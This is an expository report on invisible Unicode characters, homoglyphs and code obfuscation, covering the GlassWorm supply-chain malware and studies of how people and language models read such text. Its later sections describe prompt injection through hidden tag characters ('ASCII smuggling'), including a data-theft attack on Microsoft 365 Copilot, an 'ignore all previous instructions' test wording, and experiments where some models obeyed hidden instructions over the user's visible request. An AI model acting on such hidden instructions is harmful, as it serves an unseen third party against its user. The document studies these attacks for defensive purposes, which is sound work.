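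### GlassWorm and its empty strings

The security company Aikido found the first packages of this kind in March 2025 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, as Makari recounts in *The Return of the Invisible Threat*. The best-known campaign became public that October, when another company, Koi Security, named it GlassWorm.

Unicode includes invisible characters that have legitimate uses. A variation selector, for example, sets the style of the character before it, such as showing an emoji in colour, and usually draws nothing by itself. There are enough of these characters that a sequence of them can encode any text, as dots and dashes do in Morse code. GlassWorm contained an entire program encoded this way and placed between quotation marks, where it looked like an empty string. A short piece of ordinary JavaScript decoded the string and ran the result.

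In Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it*, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, compares this to a typewriter that mixes coloured inks so subtly that the letters still look black. The comparison fits only the hidden part of GlassWorm's code. Makari notes that the call to `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code, stood out, and that only its input seemed to be empty. A legitimate program has no reason to run an empty string, so a careful reader could have become suspicious without seeing the hidden characters, which a well-made Trojan Source line would not allow.

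The characters are variation selectors, as OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* correctly says. Makari calls them private-use characters, as does *GlassWorm* (2026), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods that now lists "Invisible Unicode" as a separate technique. A scanner that looks only for private-use characters would miss variation selectors.

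The October attack spread through Open VSX, a public registry of extensions for VS Code and similar editors. On 17 October 2025 it compromised seven extensions, which had been downloaded about 10,700 times by then, according to iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions*. The malware stole passwords and access keys for npm and GitHub and tried to empty cryptocurrency wallets, as SecurityWeek reports in *Supply Chain Attack Targets VS Code Extensions With ‘GlassWorm’ Malware*.

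Koi found the worm because an extension called CodeJoy began making network connections unrelated to its function, according to heise online's *Dangerous and invisible worm found in Visual Studio Code extensions*. Editors set to update automatically would have installed the new version, the article adds. The Eclipse Foundation, which operates the registry, reports in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that the attackers also had genuine publishing keys, which developers had leaked by mistake. Most of the people affected probably never looked at the code, so the invisible characters could deceive only researchers and automatic scanners.

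The number of victims is uncertain. Reported downloads soon reached 35,800, but the Eclipse Foundation says that bots and the attackers' own promotion inflated this figure. Koi Security later wrote of more than 45,000 victims, apparently by adding up downloads. Koi Security (2025) found more solid evidence on the attackers' own server, a partial list of victims that included dozens of developers and organisations, among them a government body in the Middle East. The Eclipse Foundation also disputes the word "worm", because the malware stole credentials that could help attackers spread it but did not copy itself from machine to machine.

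### Commits under a developer's own name

By the end of October 2025, the same hidden code was appearing in GitHub projects. A developer contacted Aikido after noticing that several of his projects had received updates that appeared to come from him. The updates made realistic small improvements and bug fixes in each project's usual style, but each ended with the same extra line, and the email address of the person who had saved the change was "null". Makari writes that neither GitHub's website nor VS Code showed any sign of the hidden characters, although some editors had marked them faintly in earlier cases. The 2021 fixes to GitHub and VS Code had dealt with direction controls and, in VS Code, homoglyphs.

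Scientific American describes attackers who submit what seem to be small fixes, but other accounts suggest that code reviewers often had no say. *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the attackers used stolen credentials to force changes directly into the main version of more than 300 projects, so nobody had to approve a pull request. The disguise may have delayed discovery, but we can't tell from these cases how often a reviewer would have accepted the change.

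Makari suspects that a language model wrote the realistic parts, because tailoring so many changes by hand would take too long. He also mentions a simpler possibility, that the attackers reused earlier commits. OpenSourceMalware describes a related attack on Python projects that used this method. The attackers took the latest genuine commit, added their code, and kept the original author and message, which makes the change convincing because most of it is real.

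### How the disguise changed

GlassWorm soon switched from invisible characters to other ways of hiding its code. When it returned in late November 2025, Koi Security found the hidden code in compiled programs, and in December it found the code in encrypted JavaScript. Early in 2026, many extensions contained no malware but caused the editor to install a second extension that did, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) reports that invisible characters returned in March, and SC Media describes a later group of extensions that fetched their malware from elsewhere.

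| When | What was affected | How the code was hidden | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 extensions at first | Invisible characters | iTnews |
| 6 November 2025 | 3 extensions, about 10,000 downloads | Invisible characters | Koi Security |
| Late November 2025 | 34 extensions in two marketplaces | Compiled programs | Koi Security |
| December 2025 | 3 extensions, 50,000 downloads | Encrypted JavaScript | Koi Security |
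| From 31 January 2026 | At least 72 extensions | Often in a second extension | The Hacker News |
| March 2026 | At least 151 GitHub projects, plus npm packages and an extension | Invisible characters | Makari |
| After March 2026 | 73 extensions, some of them still inactive | Outside the extension | SC Media |

Koi believes the attackers read its reports and changed their methods in response. That would explain the changes in November and December, but the return of invisible characters in March suggests the technique still worked well enough after five months of publicity.

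The largest figure for the March attacks is OpenSourceMalware's count of at least 433 affected projects, packages and extensions. It linked reports by three companies through an address on the Solana blockchain that the malware used to find its current server. The link looks strong, but the total includes attacks that didn't use invisible code. More than 200 were on Python projects, where the attackers used ordinary encoding that appeared on the screen as a long run of meaningless letters. Another 72 were on extensions, and OpenSourceMalware describes finding the invisible characters in one it examined. The best-supported number is Aikido's 151 GitHub projects, which is a minimum because Aikido found them by searching for the visible line that did the decoding, and many affected projects had already disappeared.

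By 16 March, the attackers had infected two previously clean packages that together had about 135,000 downloads a month, according to Scientific American.

On 26 May 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, cut the attackers off from the infected machines by disrupting all four channels they used to send instructions. The activity continued, and in October *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) reported two malicious VS Code themes with thousands of installs in a group linked to GlassWorm.

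Invisible characters have also spread to other kinds of crime. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) describes fraudulent emails, up to 2.37 million on a weekday, in which invisible characters split up words that a spam filter might look for. Here the recipient reads the intended message, but the filter fails to recognise it.

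### What a model could see in the stored text

A language model that receives a file's text gets the characters in their stored order. In the commenting-out example, it gets the administrator check inside the comment, as the compiler does. A person reviewing the change could therefore conclude that the check runs, while a model could correctly report that it is commented out.

The contrast is greatest with GlassWorm, where a person sees two quotation marks with nothing between them, but the file contains, according to OpenSourceMalware, a string of thousands of characters. A model could flag this string as suspicious without decoding it, but a simple program that counts the characters in each line could do the same more reliably and with less computation.

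A model might be more useful for judging what a simple search turns up. Almost all of GitHub's 2,096 files were harmless, and a scanner that only looks for control characters can't distinguish a badly formed Hebrew message from a disguised condition. A model that reads the message and the code around it might be able to tell them apart. Aikido says its detection tools include language models, but its GlassWorm reports don't give figures for how much they contribute.

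A model has this advantage only if it receives the stored characters. If it works from a screenshot, it gets the same misleading picture as a person. Reading the stored characters also wouldn't have been enough to catch the versions of GlassWorm that kept their code in compiled programs or in a separate extension. A model can also treat hidden text as an instruction, so its access to the stored file may be a weakness as well as an advantage.

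## Do language models act on characters that people cannot see?

Hidden text can steer a language model only if the characters reach the model, which they won't if another program removes them first. The model must then decode them into words and obey those words, even though the user neither wrote nor saw them. If any of these steps fails, the model gives an ordinary reply, so replies alone don't show which step failed.

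Invisible characters that a model can't decode may still cause it to misread the visible text around them. A model may also decode a hidden message and warn the user instead of obeying it.

### Why tokenizers keep what screens leave out

Tokenizers work from the stored text, so whether a font displays a character doesn't affect them. Most current tokenizers have a token for every possible byte, so they can represent even a very rare character as a short sequence of tokens.

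*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark documents with invisible characters, so that authors can find out whether someone trained a model on their work. The researchers started with the 235 characters that Unicode classes as control or format characters, and kept the 130 that had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a data file. They then tested ten tokenizers. Nine, including those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, recognised all 130 characters, while the tokenizer of T5-small, an older Google model, ignored six. The tokenizer of Mistral-7B, an open model, used four tokens for each of 105 characters, probably one per byte. A hidden message can therefore take up more of a model's input than the same words written normally.

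Models have probably been trained on text containing such characters too. Li and colleagues rebuilt six published procedures for cleaning training text. Five removed none of the 130 characters, and the sixth removed seven. GitHub and three other websites that are common sources of training data also preserved all 130, while PDF files preserved at most 20.

### Hidden characters as noise

Early research tried to confuse models rather than send them messages. In *Bad Characters*, published a few months before Trojan Source, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested five open-source and three commercial language systems on tasks including translation and detecting abusive comments. They made four kinds of change that a reader would not notice: adding invisible characters, swapping in homoglyphs, reordering text with direction controls, and adding letters that a control character then deleted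 from the display. A single change could make a system much less accurate, and three were enough to break most of them.

One detector rated "You are a coward and a fool" as 96.8% toxic, but 8.2% toxic when it contained hidden characters. Google found about 990 million results for "The meaning of life" and none for the same words with 250 invisible characters among them.

These systems received the hidden characters but couldn't interpret them. Many replaced anything outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, and an invisible character inside a word could also split the word. The researchers used a search program to find the most damaging changes, which took about seven minutes per sentence in the main translation test. Their results therefore show what a determined attacker could do. A stray invisible character would usually do less harm.

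Reordering could mislead people without confusing the model. In one example, the screen showed "Send money to account 1234", but the file stored the digits as 4321. A system that translated the sentence into French correctly translated the stored text, giving the account number as 4321.

### Messages that only a model could read

In January 2024, Riley Goodside, known for experiments with language models, showed that ChatGPT could follow invisible instructions. Pasted text that looked ordinary made it create an image that wasn't requested in the visible words. The linguistics blog Language Log recounts the discovery in an October 2024 post, *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*.

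Goodside used tag characters, which are Unicode characters that mirror the letters, digits and punctuation of an English keyboard but are usually invisible. They were meant to label the language of a text, but Unicode has since abandoned that use. According to Microsoft (2026), ordinary email now routinely uses them only in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, each of which contains a short sequence of tags.

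GlassWorm needed a visible line of JavaScript to decode its hidden code, but a language model may decode tag characters itself. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, called this use of tag characters ASCII smuggling, after the older standard that the tags mirror. His post *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions* explains that language models often interpret the hidden text as ordinary letters. Rehberger suspected that they had learned to do so from tag characters in their training data, and later tests of data-cleaning procedures make this more plausible.

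Rehberger also used the technique in an attack that took private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by August 2024. Another researcher, Joseph Thacker, found it "really mind-blowing" that GPT-4 and Claude Opus could understand the invisible tags, according to Ars Technica, as quoted by Language Log.

Whether the tags are invisible depends on the software. Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, put the blog's name in tag characters between two square brackets and invited readers to open the file. Some saw only the brackets. Others also saw a row of accented letters and boxes, because their browsers had guessed the wrong encoding. Liberman thought it would probably be better if programs always displayed tags as gibberish.

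### Trivia questions with a second answer

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models on 30 trivia questions to measure how often they decode and obey invisible text. Each question had an ordinary visible answer, but invisible characters encoded an instruction to reply with a different word, such as "VIOLET". A reply counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

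Half of the hidden messages used tag characters and half used another set of invisible characters. Depending on the condition, Graves gave the models no hint, told them which characters were present and that they encoded an instruction, or gave them the full decoding rules. In a fourth condition, the models got the full rules, but the hidden text was worded like an attack and began by telling them to ignore all previous instructions. Graves tested each model in every condition with and without a tool for running Python code. The experiment produced 8,308 replies, including replies to ordinary questions used as a control.

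| Model | Compliance without the code tool | Compliance with the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made a large difference because a model could decode the message with a few lines of Python, which is easier than working out each letter itself. But the table averages over four levels of help, three of which included hints. When given no hints, each model complied at most 1.1% of the time without the tool and between 0 and 11% of the time with it. With the tool and hints, Claude Opus 4 complied every time when the message was in tag characters.

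The high figures therefore show mainly that models can decode hidden text when told it is there. Graves likewise treats the hinted results as a measure of ability and the unhinted ones as a measure of what models do spontaneously. The hints were in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator of an AI product gives the model. Someone who hides text in a document normally can't change the system prompt. Decoding rules placed there could also reasonably imply that the operator wants the model to use them.

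The results for attack-like wording give some evidence that decoding a message and obeying it are separate. With this wording, compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, even though the models always had full decoding rules, which they had in only some of the other cases. Both models could presumably decode the messages but were less likely to obey them. For Claude Sonnet 4, compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. Graves suggests that the commanding tone may have made it more obedient, but the additional decoding rules could explain the rise just as well.

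None of this involved source code. A coding agent can usually run code, as the models could in the riskier half of the experiment, but its task is different and it has no particular reason to decode invisible characters in a file. Newer models have also replaced all five that Graves tested.

### When the hidden request is easy to grant

In another study, models received no hints but followed hidden instructions much more often. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) introduces a tool for teachers who want to know when students paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the reply unread. The tool uses invisible tag characters to add an instruction to the assignment, telling the model to begin with a reminder about doing one's own work and end with a fixed phrase that the teacher can search for later. The researchers recommend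 telling students in advance that teachers may check their submissions.

Each model received four assignments three times each, some asking for short pieces of code and others for short essays. Gemini, Grok 4 Fast, the larger of two Qwen models, and older versions of Claude and GPT-4 included the phrase in all twelve trials. DeepSeek's models and Codestral, Mistral's model for programming, included it in fewer than half. The smaller Qwen model received the characters but never included the phrase. The GPT-5 series never included it either, probably because OpenAI removed the characters before they reached the models. The published ratings also take account of other people's reports.

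This result contrasts with Graves's Reverse CAPTCHA study, which also tested the Claude 4 generation and found that it almost never obeyed unhinted messages. A likely reason is that the classroom instruction doesn't conflict with the user's request. The model can write the essay and add two lines, whereas a model in Graves's test had to give a wrong answer and leave out the right one. Graves also counted a reply with both answers as only partial compliance, and half of the messages used characters that don't mirror the alphabet. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most, but a low compliance rate in one test doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore a more modest hidden request.

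In August 2026, Aiersilan and colleagues tested newer models. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each obeyed the hidden instruction in all six of their trials. GPT-5.6 Sol gave no sign of having received it. Claude Opus 5 began its reply by telling the user that the message contained instructions in hidden characters and that it had not followed them. It also summarised the instructions. This is more useful to a person who can't see the characters than silently ignoring them would be.

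The researchers then added a visible request for a reply with no opening remarks, reminders or closing line, which contradicted the hidden one. Gemini 3.1 Pro still obeyed the hidden text in all six trials and Grok 4.5 in five, while the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash followed the visible request every time. In a repeat of the test on Grok's website, the model mentioned conflicting instructions in its displayed reasoning and chose the invisible ones. The researchers think the larger models preferred a specific instruction to a general rule about format. When a visible warning told the models to ignore any instructions in the pasted text, none obeyed the hidden text more than once. The samples are small, but they show that models don't always give priority to what the user can see.

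There is less evidence that attackers use hidden instructions in practice. Microsoft found the fraudulent emails that used invisible characters to split up words while searching for messages to AI assistants, but a sample of the emails contained no such messages. Before the senders started using tag characters in February 2026, the search results, excluding flag emojis, were mostly harmless leftovers from mail systems and researchers' own tests. This evidence covers only email.

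### Altered code and a question with one right answer

Hidden characters that carry no message can also affect how a model interprets code. Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, applied the four kinds of change from *Bad Characters* to 300 JavaScript solutions from LeetCode, a website with programming exercises. They gave a model the altered code and the original description of what it should do, and asked it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the two matched.

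Each kind of change had five strengths, from 20% to 100% of the characters it could affect. That made 1,500 questions per kind, and the table shows how many each model answered correctly.

| Change to the code | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Homoglyphs | 1,064 | 1,038 | 10 |
| Invisible characters | 819 | 866 | 15 |
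| Reordering | 656 | 496 | 12 |
| Deleted letters | 510 | 287 | 14 |

GPT-4o, the newest model, scored far lower than the older ones, but this result is hard to interpret because the correct answer was always "Yes". A program that answered "Yes" to everything would have got a perfect score. GPT-4o may have answered "No" because it couldn't follow the altered code, or because it noticed the strange characters and rejected the code as suspicious.

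Wen and colleagues favour the explanation that GPT-4o treated the changed characters as suspicious, because it output "No" almost as consistently when 20% of the characters had changed as when all of them had. They infer that OpenAI had added some fixed safeguard, but acknowledge that their study design can't establish why the model answered as it did.

The answer "No" may have been correct, because much of the altered code would not have run and so didn't do what the description said. Compilers usually reject invisible characters and direction controls in the middle of ordinary code, and they don't recognise a command whose letters have been replaced by homoglyphs. The researchers scored the models against what a person would see on the screen, but GPT-4o's answers were closer to how a compiler would treat the file.

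Including some descriptions that didn't match would have shown whether GPT-4o could still distinguish good code from bad. Asking it for a reason would also have helped. Even the mildest version changed a fifth of the available characters, so the results are weak evidence about a disguise like those in Trojan Source, which may need only one or two characters.

### Do newer models recover the intended text?

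A word containing a homoglyph looks normal, so a person reads it as the intended word. Newer models can often identify the intended word too, but they seem to do so partly by predicting which word is likely to appear there.

Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, wanted to make homework questions that chatbots would get wrong. Swapping in homoglyphs alone didn't work well. ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a well-known question about irrational numbers even when nearly every character had changed and people found it hard to read. They could also answer when the word "rational" was missing, restoring it without comment. The researchers concluded that such textbook questions were in the models' training data and that the models were filling in the familiar version.

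So the researchers changed the questions slightly and put a look-alike character where it would affect the answer. One classic puzzle starts with an 8-gallon jug of water. They replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6, and Gemini solved the puzzle for 8 gallons, though a person would have read it as 6. In another case, ChatGPT wrote that some symbols hadn't displayed properly, called the problem standard, and solved the textbook version.

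Replacing more characters sometimes made the trick less effective. When four identical look-alikes of the digit 7 appeared in one formula, ChatGPT took them all for the Greek letter π, factored it out, and could do the rest of the working. When only one digit was a look-alike, ChatGPT assumed the usual number and solved a different problem.

The main experiment used 69 questions, and the researchers kept trying until the model failed. This took an average of 1.54 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.67 for Gemini, with about three altered characters each time. An ordinary homoglyph would cause failures less often than this, because the researchers chose characters that the models had already failed to identify. In at least one case, the model failed with no characters altered, so not every failure was due to a look-alike.

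The behavior seen with homework could also matter in code review. Recovering the expected word helps when a homoglyph is a typing mistake, but not when a file contains two functions with look-alike names, such as the two versions of `sayHello`. A model that silently treats them as one name would make the same mistake as the human reviewer, even though it received the characters that distinguish them.

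### What AI developers say about filtering

A developer can remove suspicious characters before a model receives them, and OpenAI appears to do this for tag characters in ChatGPT. Li and colleagues asked three chatbots to repeat text that contained their set of 130 invisible characters. When the text was typed in, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat returned all 130, but ChatGPT returned only 32. It returned 33 when the text came from a text file. The 130 very likely include Unicode's 97 tag characters, because Unicode classes them as format characters. Removing those 97 would leave 33, the same number ChatGPT returned from the text file.

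Graves's results fit this explanation. With the code tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the messages written in the other set of invisible characters but almost none of those written in tag characters. Graves suggested that OpenAI's tokenizers might merge the tag characters, but the test by Li and colleagues makes this less likely, at least for GPT-4o's tokenizer.

However, a model's failure to respond to hidden text is weak evidence that the characters were filtered out. Aiersilan and colleagues concluded that tag characters don't get through the tokenizers of Mistral's larger models, yet Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, could repeat every character in the other study. The two studies may have tested different versions, or the larger models may have received the tags but failed to decode them.

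Google took a different position after the security company FireTail told it on 18 September 2025 that the Gemini assistant could follow instructions hidden in tag characters. According to the security news site BeyondMachines, Google classed the problem as social engineering, meaning that an attacker has to trick a person, and declined to fix it. Aiersilan and colleagues also cite Google as having no plans to remove the characters, which is consistent with their tests, where Gemini followed such instructions. Google's view makes some sense for a chatbot whose user has to paste in the text, but it is less convincing for an assistant that opens emails or files by itself, because the attacker then doesn't have to trick anyone.

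Microsoft recommends removing or normalizing tag characters and other invisible characters before text reaches an AI assistant. It also advises treating tags as a strong warning sign, because they rarely occur in ordinary mail except in the three flag emojis. Graves also recommends filtering but warns against deleting every invisible character. Some Indian scripts and many emojis need invisible joiners to display correctly.

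The standard Unicode clean-up steps were not designed to stop text from carrying hidden information. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) measured how much information homoglyphs and invisible characters could still hide in text in 40 languages after such steps. The mildest form of normalization left 99% of this capacity on average, and a stricter one left 83%. A check for mixed scripts left 93%. After that check, text in the Latin alphabet kept at least 94% of its capacity for homoglyphs, while text in many South and South-East Asian scripts kept only about 65%.

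## Does obfuscated code confuse people and models in the same way?

Obfuscated code is code that someone has changed, usually with an automatic tool, to make it hard to understand without altering what it does. All of it is visible, whereas homoglyphs and invisible characters work because the screen hides something. Companies obfuscate software to slow down people who want to copy it or cheat in a game, and malware authors do it to slow down analysts.

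Obfuscated code looks strange at first glance, unlike underhanded code, which has to look innocent. A reviewer can reject a pull request full of meaningless names without working out what it does. Outside code review, a strange appearance is weaker evidence of bad intent, because many honest companies obfuscate or compress the JavaScript on their websites.

### What each technique takes away

Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, sort obfuscation techniques into changes to layout, control flow and data. The main layout technique is renaming. These two Python functions do the same thing:

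```
def average_price(prices):
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)

def f(a):
    return sum(a) / len(a)
```

Most programmers could still tell that the second version computes an average, because it is short and uses two familiar built-in functions. They would have far fewer clues in a program with hundreds of functions given names like `f` or `a7`. Renaming permanently removes the original names but leaves the program's structure intact.

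Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run. *Flattening* cuts a function into small blocks and puts them in a loop, where a variable decides which block runs next. The steps still run in the right order, but the layout of the code no longer shows that order. An *opaque predicate* is a condition whose result is known when the code is obfuscated but has to be worked out by a reader. For example, n × (n + 1) is even for every whole number n, so a test for this always succeeds. The branch for failure never runs, so it can contain any amount of plausible code that takes up the reader's time and attention.

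Some tools also encode strings, replacing a message such as "Wrong password" with code that builds the text when the program runs. Programmers often navigate an unfamiliar program by searching its code for a message it displays, and encoding makes that impossible. Other tools replace a simple operation, such as a comparison, with a call to a function stored elsewhere under a meaningless name.

Obfuscation tools often combine several techniques. *Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (2023), an early study of models on obfuscated code, shows a tiny program that displays "Hello World!" beside its obfuscated version. The obfuscated version is a dense block of code in which the greeting is one item in a list of otherwise meaningless strings.

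### Finding the fuel gauge

Ceccato and colleagues ran five experiments with 74 students at four universities. The students worked on a car-racing game and a chat program, each a little over 1,000 lines of Java. They had to answer two questions about a program, such as which lines count the laps, and make two changes, such as stopping the car from using fuel. They could run the program and use a debugger to pause it and see what it was doing.

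Three of the experiments compared obfuscated code with clear code. The times in the table are averages for correct answers to the questions.

| Students | Code | Questions answered correctly | Changes made correctly | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's | Clear | 11 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 7.4 minutes |
| | Renamed | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 19.0 minutes |
| 22 doctoral | Clear | 23 of 38 | 33 of 38 | 4.8 minutes |
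| | Renamed | 27 of 44 | 24 of 40 | 12.5 minutes |
| 16 master's | Clear | 20 of 32 | 21 of 32 | 4.2 minutes |
| | Opaque predicates | 19 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 5.2 minutes |

With renamed code, correct answers took about two and a half times as long in both groups, and the share of successful changes across the two groups fell from 86% to 53%. Opaque predicates roughly tripled program length but didn't measurably reduce success. Correct changes did take three minutes longer on average.

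This is surprising, because renaming is by far the simpler technique. A likely reason is that opaque predicates left the names in place, so a student who wanted to change the fuel level could search for "fuel". A student using a debugger would also skip the dead code, because a debugger only steps through code that runs.

The other two experiments compared the techniques directly, with 26 students, and found no significant difference in the number of correct answers. In one of them, bachelor's students averaged 33 minutes per correct answer with renamed code and 18 minutes with opaque predicates. Almost none of these students managed to change the code with either technique. The evidence that renaming is the greater obstacle therefore comes partly from comparing different, small groups.

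Changing how a program handles data can also slow attackers. Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella (2016), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, tested VarMerge, which merges variables, and found that students completed only a sixth as many successful attacks in the same amount of time.

### Flattened code, with and without tools

In *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs*, Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2025) gave 152 master's students in Turin small C programs with a planted bug. One program was a tic-tac-toe game that altered the board when the player won, so that the computer won instead. The students had 70 minutes per program to find and fix the bug, using their own computers and debuggers. The researchers had flattened every program in one of two ways, or both, and encoded its strings.

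Between 64% and 88% of the students succeeded on code with one form of flattening, depending on the program and the form. Between 33% and 62% succeeded on code with both forms, and they needed about six minutes more.

The doubly flattened programs were also much longer. An arithmetic quiz, for example, grew from 219 lines to 1,024. Regano and colleagues found that a program's length predicted students' success about as well as which program and technique they had received. The students may have struggled as much with the amount of code as with its tangled order. Only a shorter warm-up task used clear code, so the experiment can't show how much flattening hindered them overall.

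People do much worse when they can't run the code. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 undergraduates to work out with pencil and paper what functions would return. Each function had fewer than 15 lines before obfuscation, and each student answered 12 questions. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Version | JavaScript | Python | Both |
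|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 38% | 40% |
| Meaningless names | 21% | 53% | 39% |
| Misleading names | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| Changed control flow | 26% | 43% | 34% |
| Meaningless names and changed control flow | 16% | 48% | 31% |

The students answered the original versions in 140 seconds on average and took about a minute longer with the obfuscated ones. When the JavaScript tool also rewrote ordinary numbers in hexadecimal, some students replied with strings like "0x0" or wrote "I don't know".

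Every kind of obfuscation reduced students' accuracy in JavaScript, but in Python they did better on all the obfuscated versions than on the original. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged hasty guesses, while meaningless names made students trace the steps. That is possible, but each percentage for one language is based on only about 60 answers, so the 15-point gain from renaming could be due to chance. The researchers also say more testing is needed. Sixteen of the students had never used JavaScript and 14 had never used Python, which helps explain the low scores on unobfuscated code.

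Together, the experiments suggest that names matter most when a reader has to find the right place in a large program. A 15-line function requires little searching, and a patient reader can follow its steps whatever the variables are called. The JavaScript results fit this explanation less well, because renaming reduced accuracy at least as much as the control-flow changes did.

### Atoms of confusion

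*Understanding misunderstandings in source code* (Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues, 2017) introduced "atoms of confusion", small code patterns that mislead programmers. The study counted a reader as confused if they predicted a different output from the one the code produced.

"Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code" tested 19 potentially confusing patterns from winning entries in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose entrants try to write confusing programs. Seventy-three people worked out the output of short pieces of code, with each pattern and with a plainer equivalent. Fifteen of the patterns caused significantly more errors than the plainer code.

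The number `013` had the largest effect: the share of correct answers was 60 percentage points lower than with `11`. In C, a leading zero means that a number is in base 8, so `013` is eleven. The smallest confirmed effect was 10 points, for the condition `if (4 % 2)`, which is false because 4 divided by 2 leaves a remainder of zero and C treats zero as false.

Macros also caused many errors. If a macro is defined as `64 - 1`, doubling it gives 62 instead of 126, because the compiler expands the expression to `64 - 1 * 2` and multiplies first. Assignments inside an `if` condition, the pattern used in the attempted Linux backdoor, were among the most confusing.

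In a second experiment, Gopstein and colleagues gave 43 people tidied-up versions of four contest winners, with or without the atoms. People given a version without the atoms were five times as likely to get the entire output right and a quarter as likely to give up.

Unlike flattened code, these patterns don't look suspicious. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found them about once every 23 lines in 14 popular C and C++ projects, including Linux. A reviewer can't reject every change that contains one, so these patterns are useful to someone writing underhanded code.

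Error rates are an imperfect measure of understanding. *Thinking aloud about confusing code* studied professionals and students as they worked through confusing code aloud, and concluded that people could answer correctly without understanding the code, or incorrectly despite understanding it.

### Models predicting and restoring code

*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) tested how well models predict the output of obfuscated Java programs, some of them from HumanEval-X, the collection that Nguyen and colleagues used. The researchers renamed identifiers, added dead code, flattened the control flow or routed calls through extra functions. The models' first answers were consistently less accurate on the obfuscated programs than on the originals.

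Models therefore lose accuracy on the same broad kinds of code as people. The published comparison combines all four techniques, so it can't show whether renaming or flattening is harder for a model. The models also worked in a different programming language from the students, so their scores can't be compared directly. HumanEval-X has been public for years, and models have probably seen many of the original programs. Obfuscation may make it harder for them to recall those programs as well as to reason about the code.

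A model can also try to make obfuscated code readable again. *JsDeObsBench* (2025), a test with 36,260 obfuscated JavaScript programs and 4,515 malicious ones, found that models were good at this. Their versions scored up to 1.72 times as high for simplicity as the comparison tools' versions and were closer to the original code. However, a restored program can be simple because the model left out part of the program.

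*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) scored the wording and meaning of pseudocode separately. Pseudocode here is the rough source code that a tool reconstructs from a compiled program. The table shows the scores before and after Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, tried to restore the code. Bogus control flow adds branches that never run, and instruction substitution replaces a simple calculation with a longer equivalent.

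| Obfuscation | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogus control flow | Consistency of wording | 33.2% | 49.4% |
| | Preservation of meaning | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Instruction substitution | Consistency of wording | 87.0% | 85.3% |
| | Preservation of meaning | 86.2% | 86.3% |

With bogus control flow, the model improved the wording much more than the meaning. Someone who judged the result by how familiar it looked could easily overestimate how much the model had recovered. With instruction substitution, the code was already fairly close to the original, and the model changed little. These results come from one model, and stronger ones may do better.

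### The same code in front of both readers

The most direct comparison of people and models is *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, which linked a model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, to programmers' brain activity. The recordings came from an earlier experiment in which 24 programmers worked out the output of Java snippets, some with atoms of confusion and some with plainer equivalents. The researchers measured a signal that peaks about 0.6 seconds after the eyes settle on a spot. The same signal occurs when people read a sentence ending in a plausible but unexpected word.

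In the confusing snippets, this signal tended to be stronger where the code was less predictable to Qwen2.5-Coder, with a correlation of 0.47. In the plainer snippets, the correlation was only 0.05. Results were similar for five other models.

The researchers then tried to find confusing code automatically by looking for peaks in the model's surprise. The peaks picked out 46 of the 72 known atoms, but also 27 of the 72 plainer equivalents. Some of those 27 may also have been confusing, since the researchers chose them only as the less confusing of two versions. Even so, a reviewer relying on this method would miss about a third of the atoms and check many lines that were probably fine.

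Surprise is also different from error. A programmer who doesn't know the rule about leading zeros will read `013` as thirteen and feel no surprise. Such mistakes are especially dangerous in code review, because nothing prompts the reader to look again. A model may assign `013` a low probability and still calculate correctly with it. The study didn't compare the answers of people and models, so it shows that the same places tend to stand out to both, but not that both misread them.

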